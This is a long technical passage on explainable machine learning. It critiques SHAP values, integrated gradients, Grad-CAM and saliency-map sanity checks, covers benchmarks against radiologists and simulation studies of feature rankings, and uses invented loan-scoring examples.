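Their definition of "irrelevant" comes from logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any feature were dropped. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to none of these minimal sets.

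Their example is a small decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain has all four features at 0, so the output is 0. As long as features 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, the output is 0 whatever feature 1 is. No smaller set of features guarantees this output, and no other minimal set exists, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

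| Feature | Role in this prediction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | +0.1719 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Relevant | −0.1198 each |

Feature 1 gets the largest Shapley value in absolute size. Three of the 16 possible inputs produce a 1, so the average output is 3/16. All three have feature 1 at 0, so fixing it at 0 doubles the average to 3/8. But once features 2, 3 and 4 are fixed at their actual values, feature 1 makes no difference. The Shapley formula averages the effect of fixing feature 1 over all these stages, including those where the other features differ from their actual values.

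The null-effects condition still holds here. It requires a score of 0 only for features that don't change the average in any combination, and feature 1 changes it in most. The dispute is over what users think a score of 0 means. Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get 0, and a reader could easily take that to include feature 1.

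To find out how common the problem is, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature that outranked a relevant one. This figure makes the problem look more frequent than it is, because one bad input out of 16 is enough to count the whole function. In the same data, about 10% of the individual inputs have this misranking, and about 0.16% have an irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the example. An error in one ranking out of ten would still be a lot for a medical tool, but these are all possible functions, weighted equally, and not models that anyone has trained.

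The most common problem on their list, an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score, occurs in 99.7% of the functions but is often harmless. If the average applicant had missed half a payment, a clean record would contribute +0.4 to the refused applicant's score. The clean record is irrelevant by the logical definition, because the applicant's income and debt ratio guarantee a refusal however many payments they missed. But it still raised the score, and an applicant might well want to know that. SHAP measures how far each feature pushes the score from the baseline, while the logical definition identifies which features settle the decision.

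*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by saying that it uses the established one, from the best-known papers. It also considers the objection that its examples are artificial. Critics from the same group later found some of the same problems in practical classifiers, including decision trees. Users also rarely see exact Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical score from the estimate that the SHAP software produces, and Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between the two in their experiments.

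Their early papers call the approach fundamentally flawed, but the group has since worked on repairing it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) still considers Shapley values fundamentally important, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the formula but replaces v(S), so that a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. One way is to set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the small tree, features 2, 3 and 4 would then get 1/3 each and feature 1 would get 0. In July 2026, Marques-Silva presented the work in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, with the subtitle "From SHAP to nuSHAP".

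Computing the corrected score would also reveal which features are relevant, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that identifying these features is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. No known method can do it quickly in every case, so the corrected score would also need approximations for large models. The score also loses information about how strongly a feature affects the output. A feature that pushes the output just past the decision threshold may get the same score as one that pushes it far past.

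Marques-Silva and Huang argue convincingly against the common practice of reading the features at the top of a SHAP list as the reasons that decided the case. Their argument doesn't show that SHAP mismeasures how far each feature pushed the score.

### Questions that a SHAP value leaves open

With the extra penalty back in the formula, the refused applicant's income contributes −0.9 to the score. Raising that income from 35 to the average of 50, while the debt ratio stays at 50, raises the score by 1.2, because this removes the whole penalty and income's contribution includes only half of it. Half of the 1.2 comes at the point where income reaches 40, and the next thousand dollars would add only 0.04.

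Ragodos and colleagues explain that a SHAP value measures the effect of a feature differing from its average, not the effect of changing it a little. They suggest dividing the value by that difference, which brings it closer to the feature's real effect in the data but doesn't make the two equal. For the original linear formula, this gives −0.6 / −15 = 0.04, which is the correct weight. With the penalty, it gives 0.06, which isn't the effect of an extra thousand dollars at any income.

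Prescience's predicted risk rises when the patient breathes air with a high oxygen content. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that this is because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already at higher risk. The contribution may accurately describe the model, but it doesn't show how changing the oxygen level would affect the patient. A doctor who responded by turning the oxygen down could harm the patient.

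The preprint is less careful about prevention. It says that 20% of the risk prediction is based on drugs and settings the anaesthetist controls, and infers that a large portion of the predicted events may be preventable. That doesn't follow, because a setting's share of a prediction isn't the share of harm that changing the setting would avoid.

A low score can mislead too. The training data come from operations in which anaesthetists were constantly stepping in, so Prescience predicts hypoxaemia under normal care. A patient whom doctors reliably rescue may get a low score, and the list of contributions does not show that the patient still needs rescuing. Lundberg and colleagues hope that clear explanations will help anaesthetists notice when a prediction depends on their own actions.

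Some contributions aren't about the patient's body. The model for use before surgery relied heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one is a major trauma centre with more injured patients. A developer can learn from this that the model may not work at a third hospital, but it doesn't help an anaesthetist treat the patient. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* counts eight studies of hypoxaemia prediction, five of them from a single centre, and says that most institutions lack the live link to patient monitors that such models need.

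Doctors seem to notice that SHAP doesn't answer "what if" questions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular clinicians mostly found SHAP excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. For uncertain or complex cases, they also wanted counterfactual explanations. One suggested showing the SHAP list by default, with counterfactuals available on a click.

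## Image classifiers with randomised weights: testing heat maps

Inception v3, a version of the Google network behind the husky classifier, takes photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. SHAP can't try every combination of 89,000 pixels, and LIME has to merge them into patches. If the model is a neural network, a faster method is to use its internal calculations to give each pixel its own number. The result is a heat map, also called a saliency map. Heat maps are easy to read, so people can overlook how little some of them depend on the model.

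### From the output back to the pixels

The starting point is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input rises by a tiny amount. A procedure called backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, works backwards from the output and computes the gradients of all the pixels in one pass. The simplest heat map colours each pixel by its gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

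Here x is the image and S is the network's score for one class, such as "bird".

In a linear formula, the gradient of a feature is its weight. For the refused loan applicant, the plain gradient therefore returns the weight dump, with missed payments at the top. One alternative, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Another is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced and which measures from a baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, it gives the same contributions as the first worked example:

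| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.04 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Debt ratio | −0.05 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Networks add a problem that linear formulas don't have, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-line example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Yet x is the only feature, and it raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for "bird", making the beak slightly clearer may no longer change the score.

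Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. With a black image as the baseline, the method fades the photograph in from black and records each pixel's gradient along the way. In the one-line example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

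The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) only if the output has no jumps along the path from x′ to x. At each small step, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its small change. Adding up the steps gives the total change in output, and each pixel's contribution is its part of that sum. The penalty of 0.6 in the SHAP example is a jump, with no slope on either side, so integrated gradients would miss it and add up to −1.6 instead of −2.2. Networks built from ReLUs have no jumps, but a decision tree's output changes only in jumps.

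Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because networks usually give it a score near zero, so the pixels' contributions add up to roughly the whole score. But a black pixel then gets a contribution of exactly 0, however much it affects the network's decision. On a chest X-ray, the air from a collapsed lung appears as a dark area, so a black baseline would attribute little of the score to it.

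The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline has both at 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the first input a contribution of 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but they argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves new versions with different conditions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that contributions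 computed along other paths also add up to the change in output.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation sends gradients back through the network, but at each ReLU it sets the gradient to zero unless the unit was active and the gradient arriving there is positive. This produces much sharper pictures than the plain gradient does.

Guided backpropagation gives every feature of the refused applicant a score of 0 in the lender's two-unit network, as if none had mattered, although the ordinary gradient gives 0.04, −0.05 and −0.8. Unit A is inactive, so nothing passes through it. Unit B is active, but its outgoing weight is −1, so the gradient arriving there is negative and the rule blocks it. The scores therefore depend on how the lender happened to build the network.

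Grad-CAM works with larger units than pixels. An image network applies many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last such layer and computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, i and j run over its cells, and Z is the number of cells. αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, or roughly how much the map's pattern counts towards the class. If a cell has a value of 2 in a map with α = 0.5 and a value of 3 in a map with α = −0.4, its total is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the final ReLU turns that into 0. Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of the class. Its grid is much coarser than the photograph, so software stretches the result to fit, which makes these maps look like soft blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies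 the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Replacing what the network learned

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a real photograph, so it is hard to tell which of these methods is right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed an easier question, which is whether a heat map changes when the model does. (Adebayo also led the later study of dog-breed classifiers.)

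In the main test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. Replacing all the weights in Inception v3 took 17 steps, and they drew new heat maps at each one. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They compared the maps by eye, by rank correlation and by two measures of visual similarity.

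A second test used digit and clothing networks trained on images with shuffled labels. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. These networks got more than 95% of their training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation of how images relate to their labels should look quite different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

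| Method | After random weights | After shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit |

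Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed under random weights. For an X-ray of a child's hand, from a competition to predict bone age, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same picture for a trained network and for one with completely random weights.

A heat map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised could have been drawn before training, so it can't contain anything the network learned from the data. A developer who used such a map to check whether the husky classifier relies on snow would see the same map whether it does or not. At most, the map reflects the network's architecture, which stays the same when the weights change.

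The surviving maps are convincing because they follow the outlines of the object. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, and found them strikingly similar. They also worked out why for a network with a single small filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. This happens whether the filter is random or trained. The viewer then takes the map for an explanation, because a bird's outline seems a reasonable basis for the answer "bird".

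Heat maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input also resemble the image after the weights are randomised, but for a different reason. Both methods multiply the gradients by the image, so the image shows through even if the gradients are random. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, because the background pixels are zero and so the heat map is zero there too.

Adebayo and colleagues also check their reasoning on a linear model. Their printed formula halves the integrated gradients, which must be a mistake, since the contributions for the refused applicant would then add up to −0.8 instead of −1.6. The plain gradient, the least helpful explanation in the loan example, passes the test on such a model because it is the list of weights, and random weights make a different list. The test can therefore rule out a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's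 explanations are helpful.

### Disputes over the test

Some of the apparent failures come from how researchers draw and compare the maps. Many displays ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative, which for the lender would make a feature that helped the applicant look the same as one that hurt. In the original study, the rank correlation for integrated gradients stayed high without the signs but fell to zero almost immediately with them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same collapse after the first randomised layer, and finds that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responds to random weights. Integrated gradients therefore pass when the display keeps the signs, but someone who sees only an unsigned map still can't tell whether the weights were trained or random.

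Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the heat maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it and both be right. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, they paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

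This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, though the evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye. But a doctor with the hand X-ray still can't tell from matching maps whether the network has learned anything. This is true whether the maps match because the method ignores the network or because there is only one object to highlight.

One criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is that noisy heat maps score well on the test. The test rewards low similarity between the maps from before and after the weights are randomised, and two unrelated patterns of random speckle have a similarity near zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so the plain gradient may do well partly for that reason.

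Randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one once the weights above are random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so an unchanged explanation was partly correct.

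Binder and colleagues then ranked methods by a different test, which blurs the regions that a heat map marks as most important and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, whereas it had done worse than both in the randomisation test. They admit that blurring also has a weakness, because it gives the network unnatural pictures. They conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to detect whether random weights affect a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

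That seems right, and the hand X-ray result still holds. The network there had no trained weights left, so surviving lower layers can't explain why the two maps matched.

### Revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each heat map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise before the maps are compared. Gradient-based methods then looked worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, but the gaps between methods shrank only a little. The largest difference in similarity fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

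The second version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they spread evenly over their range and low when most are alike. An edge detector would correctly score exactly 0. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are, so a map whose highlight moved from the bird to the sky would also score 0. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best, and Hedström and colleagues judge that all of them performed poorly in absolute terms.

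Researchers still use the test, and recent versions avoid some of the criticisms. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather models, replaces all the weights at once, using five different sets of random numbers. It also compares each map with the input, which can reveal whether a method is mostly copying the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists a test in which a faithful map should stay the same. This test shifts every input by a fixed amount and adjusts the first layer to cancel the shift, so that all later calculations are unchanged.

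### Heat maps against radiologists

None of these tests can show whether a map highlights the right part of the image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared maps from seven methods with the areas radiologists had marked. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in October 2022.

The networks had learned to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, from labels for whole images, without outlines. For each finding, the researchers turned the heat map into an outline by keeping the areas above a threshold. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set, so the human benchmark is how well radiologists agree with each other. The researchers measured overlap, which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either, and hit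 rate, which is how often the map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline. A map can have low overlap and still score a hit, as in one example where the overlap was only 0.078.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it was significantly worse than the radiologists. In the study's July 2022 version, the average gap was about a quarter for overlap and 29.4% for the hit rate. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes, as expected with such a coarse grid. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. It had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, including consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material.

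The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either the network relies on the device and the map is wrong, or the network relies on something else, such as signs that the patient is very ill, and the map is right. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this difficulty with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the map were scored against a box drawn around the butterfly, highlighting the leaf would count as an error, but the leaf may have contributed to the classification.

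*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) partly avoids this problem by combining several photographs of cats and dogs into one picture, so that the evidence for "cat" can only be in the cat photographs. Grad-CAM put 94% of its highlighting on the right animal when the network was trained, but 49%, no better than chance, when the weights were random. Randomising only the top layer had the same effect. This is the best evidence here that Grad-CAM depends on what the network learned. However, the test concerns large regions, and a lung lesion may be smaller than one cell of the grid.

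More recent medical studies report better results than Saporta and colleagues, but their designs are weaker. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 95% matched the expected region completely or partly. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, and counting partial matches is a generous standard. Even so, 9% visibly highlighted artefacts in the image.

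*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, a different kind of scan. With the maps, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But each radiologist read every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scan a second time.

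Many developers don't measure even this much. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* presents example Grad-CAM maps from three datasets as validation that the model relies on clinically relevant regions. Plausible pictures like these misled viewers of the guided backpropagation maps. Grad-CAM is a better method, but a few examples can't show how often it highlights the wrong place.

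Galinkin (2022) points out in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that marking a region doesn't tell a person what in that region the model used. Even on an accurate map, a red patch over the heart could mean that the network responded to the heart's width or to a pacemaker.

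## Simulations with a known ranking of features: how attributions go wrong

Researchers who work with tables of numbers, unlike those who test heat maps, can generate the data themselves and so know how much each feature matters. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated the kind of data that lenders have. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few stronger correlations.

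They fitted a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two simpler methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They compared each ranking with the order of the weights in the formula that generated the data, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

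With independent features, every method came close to the true ranking, with rank correlations near 1 and little variation between runs. With correlated features, the median rank correlations fell, mostly to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative ones. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down a method's ranking or out of its top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up. The rank correlations cover only the top ten features, so one large error lowers them a lot. For example, swapping the first feature with the eighth and leaving the others in order gives a correlation of 0.41.

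Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and make it harder to identify what drives a model's behaviour, but this goes beyond what their experiment shows.

### The data's ranking and the model's ranking

The "true" ranking here comes from the formula that generated the data, but each model learned its own rule from that data, and an explanation of the model can be faithful only to that rule. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation misrepresents the model or that it accurately describes a model that relies on different features from the formula.

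Linear regression helps separate these causes. For a linear model, SHAP's usual contributions are again weight times distance from the average. A partial dependence plot is a straight line whose slope is the weight. Shuffling a feature with weight w raises the model's mean squared error by 2w² times the feature's variance. Given the weights, none of these results depends on the correlations between features, so correlations can disturb the ranking only by changing the weights the regression learns.

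With 50,000 rows and noise about as large as the typical spread of one feature, the usual error in a linear regression weight is about 0.004. If the other features explain 75% of a feature's variation, the error in its weight is still only 0.009. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 would practically never swap places. Linear regression would rank the features much worse only if the data were much noisier or the true weights were nearly tied.

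The other three models have more freedom in which features they use. A random forest usually considers only a random selection of features at each split, so when an important feature isn't in the selection, the tree may use a correlated one instead. The forest then relies on the correlated feature, even if the original formula gave it no weight. A method that ranks this feature highly describes the forest correctly, and a US lender would have to name the feature in a refusal letter.

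The explanation methods probably cause some of the errors too, because the usual versions average in the model's arbitrary outputs for impossible applicants, such as one with a large loan and a tiny monthly repayment.

The comparison can't show how much of the fall comes from each cause. A useful control would be to run the methods on the generating formula itself, without training a model. By the arithmetic above, SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance would rank its features correctly, however strong the correlations. The fall for trained models would then come from what they had learned, including how they treat impossible applicants.

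So the simulation is strong evidence against using attributions to find out what matters in the world, which is how many of the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues reviewed used them. It is much weaker evidence that attributions give refused applicants the wrong reasons.

Katakam faced the same ambiguity in his benchmark, which also compares explanations with a known formula. He left out the cases that the network got wrong, because it may have used other features to reach those answers. A method that gives weight to an irrelevant feature in such a case may be describing the network correctly.

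His scores also understate how well the methods did. On the linear task, the five methods' average rank correlations with the true contributions ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. But 15 of the 20 features have a true contribution of exactly 0. Unless a method gives those 15 identical scores, it ranks them in some order, and its correlation can't exceed about 0.76 even if it orders the other five perfectly.

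### Retraining the same model

The top feature can change even if the data and the kind of model stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt ratio, which are strongly correlated in typical lending data. If a lender trains the model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest, and each ranking is correct for its version.

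Their impossibility result applies when equally good models disagree about which of two features matters more. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from one model to the next. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about some of the models, unless it ties the two features, in which case it no longer ranks every feature. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

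They also derive how large the effect is for gradient boosting. Of two equally useful features with correlation ρ, the one that the first tree happens to choose gets more credit than the other by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This is 1.04 for a correlation of 0.2, 2.8 for 0.8 and 5.3 for 0.9. A single correlation as strong as the Bank simulation's median would therefore hardly matter for that model. The few stronger correlations, or many weak ones acting together, probably caused most of the error.

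Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where two features can't be separated, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. This suits a developer who wants to know which features matter in general, but it is less suitable for a refused applicant, because 24 of the 25 models never scored them. The lender could solve this by basing the decision on the 25 models' average output. By SHAP's linearity condition, averaging the signed contributions would then give the exact contributions for that combined model.

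### Several methods, several top features

People who use attributions at work often see conflicting answers for the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

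Most participants said that two explanations disagree if they have different top features, rank those features in a different order, or give one of them a different direction. One participant described a refused loan in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another. But 24 of the 25 said that the numbers aren't comparable, because LIME's are the weights of a small linear model and SHAP's are shares of a total.

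Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. The invented lender's refused applicant shows how these measures differ. The gradient, which is the list of weights, ranks missed payments first and the debt ratio second. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both rank the debt ratio first and income second, but they disagree about whether income helped.

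| Methods compared, top two features | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

These methods make different comparisons, so none of them is wrong. Users need to know which comparison they want before they can choose a method.

Few people seem to choose that way. Krishna and colleagues found that six methods often disagreed on four real datasets. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on and why. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Practice had not improved much by 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, and 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement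 or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because of the rigorous research behind it.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, and choose how much disagreement to allow. This may make the model easier to explain, but agreement does not show that the explanations are right. Katakam calls it circular to judge methods by whether they agree with each other.

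### Contributions and the next thousand dollars

A more basic difficulty remains even with one model, one method and an exact calculation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the same as SHAP's efficiency condition, that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and linearity means much the same as it does for SHAP.

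The theorem is about how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its actual value, such as whether a slightly higher income raises the score. Two invented lenders score people on income alone, and the baseline is a single applicant with an income of 50.

| Income (thousands of dollars) | 32 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
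| Lender B's score | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

An applicant with an income of 35 gets a score of 0 from both lenders, so income contributes −0.6 in both cases. Raising income by 3 improves the score at lender A and lowers it at lender B. The contribution depends only on the scores at 35 and 50, so it doesn't show the applicant how a small rise in income would change the score.

The general proof works in the same way. Choose any behaviour near the applicant's value and any number for the contribution. A model exists that has both, because its output far from the applicant can be raised or lowered until the contribution comes out right. This requires two assumptions:

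- The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, though still within the feature's possible range. Otherwise, changing the model there would not affect the contribution.
- The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the applicant with a simple function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and linear models don't.

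The theorem then says that any test based only on the contributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test is meant to detect models in which more income lowers the score. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to flag such models, and its specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed not to flag the others. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the contributions can guarantee a better combination.

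This worst-case result shows that the contributions offer no guarantee, but they might be more reliable for real trained models than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They raised and lowered features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, LIME and a smoothed gradient were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

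Attributions can be wrong even for simple models. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the contribution had the opposite sign to the curve's direction at least a quarter of the time.

People draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. The study interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the trial's result. By the theorem, that doesn't follow, even if the values are correct.

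### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what an explanation adds to what a person already knows about a model. The person knows only the family of models the lender might be using and the score it gave. Many models in the family fit that score, and usually fewer also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if the set of models that fits both has lower Rademacher complexity than the set that fits the score alone. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

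"We refused you because your score was too low" is completely faithful but rules out none of the formulas the lender might have used. By contrast, if the applicant knows that the formula is linear, the score and the three weights determine it completely. The contributions determine almost all of it, because dividing each one by the applicant's distance from the average gives the weight. Only the weight on missed payments stays unknown, because this applicant matches the average there and the contribution would be 0 whatever the weight.

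For more complex families of models, the explanations can stop being informative. Günther and colleagues prove that this happens to SHAP when the model may be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can have almost any outputs for everyone else without changing those values. The result also holds for additive models built from such trees, although SHAP reports each feature's part of an additive model exactly. If the tree's depth has a fixed limit, SHAP is informative again.

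Similarly, gradients are uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, but informative if there are limits on how steep it is and how fast its slope changes.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. That seems too strong for the refused applicant, who may only want to know about their own case. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so it's hard to judge an explanation in isolation. The proofs assume continuous features, whereas real applicants often have the same number of missed payments. Their definition of an informative explanation is all or nothing, so it can't show how much such an explanation reveals.

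Informativeness does suit regulators and courts, who want to learn from a few cases what the lender does in general. They also have reason to be suspicious, because other researchers have shown that companies can deliberately make explanations look innocent.

### Grouping features and testing directly

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and explaining decisions by group. If one version of a model gives two overlapping features contributions of −0.45 and −0.05, and the next gives them −0.10 and −0.40, the group's total is −0.50 both times. But the groups aren't always obvious, and defining them can take a lot of research when many features are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino consider the alternatives harder still, because the conditional version of SHAP needs an estimate of how all the features vary together,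 and a causal version needs a map of which features cause which.

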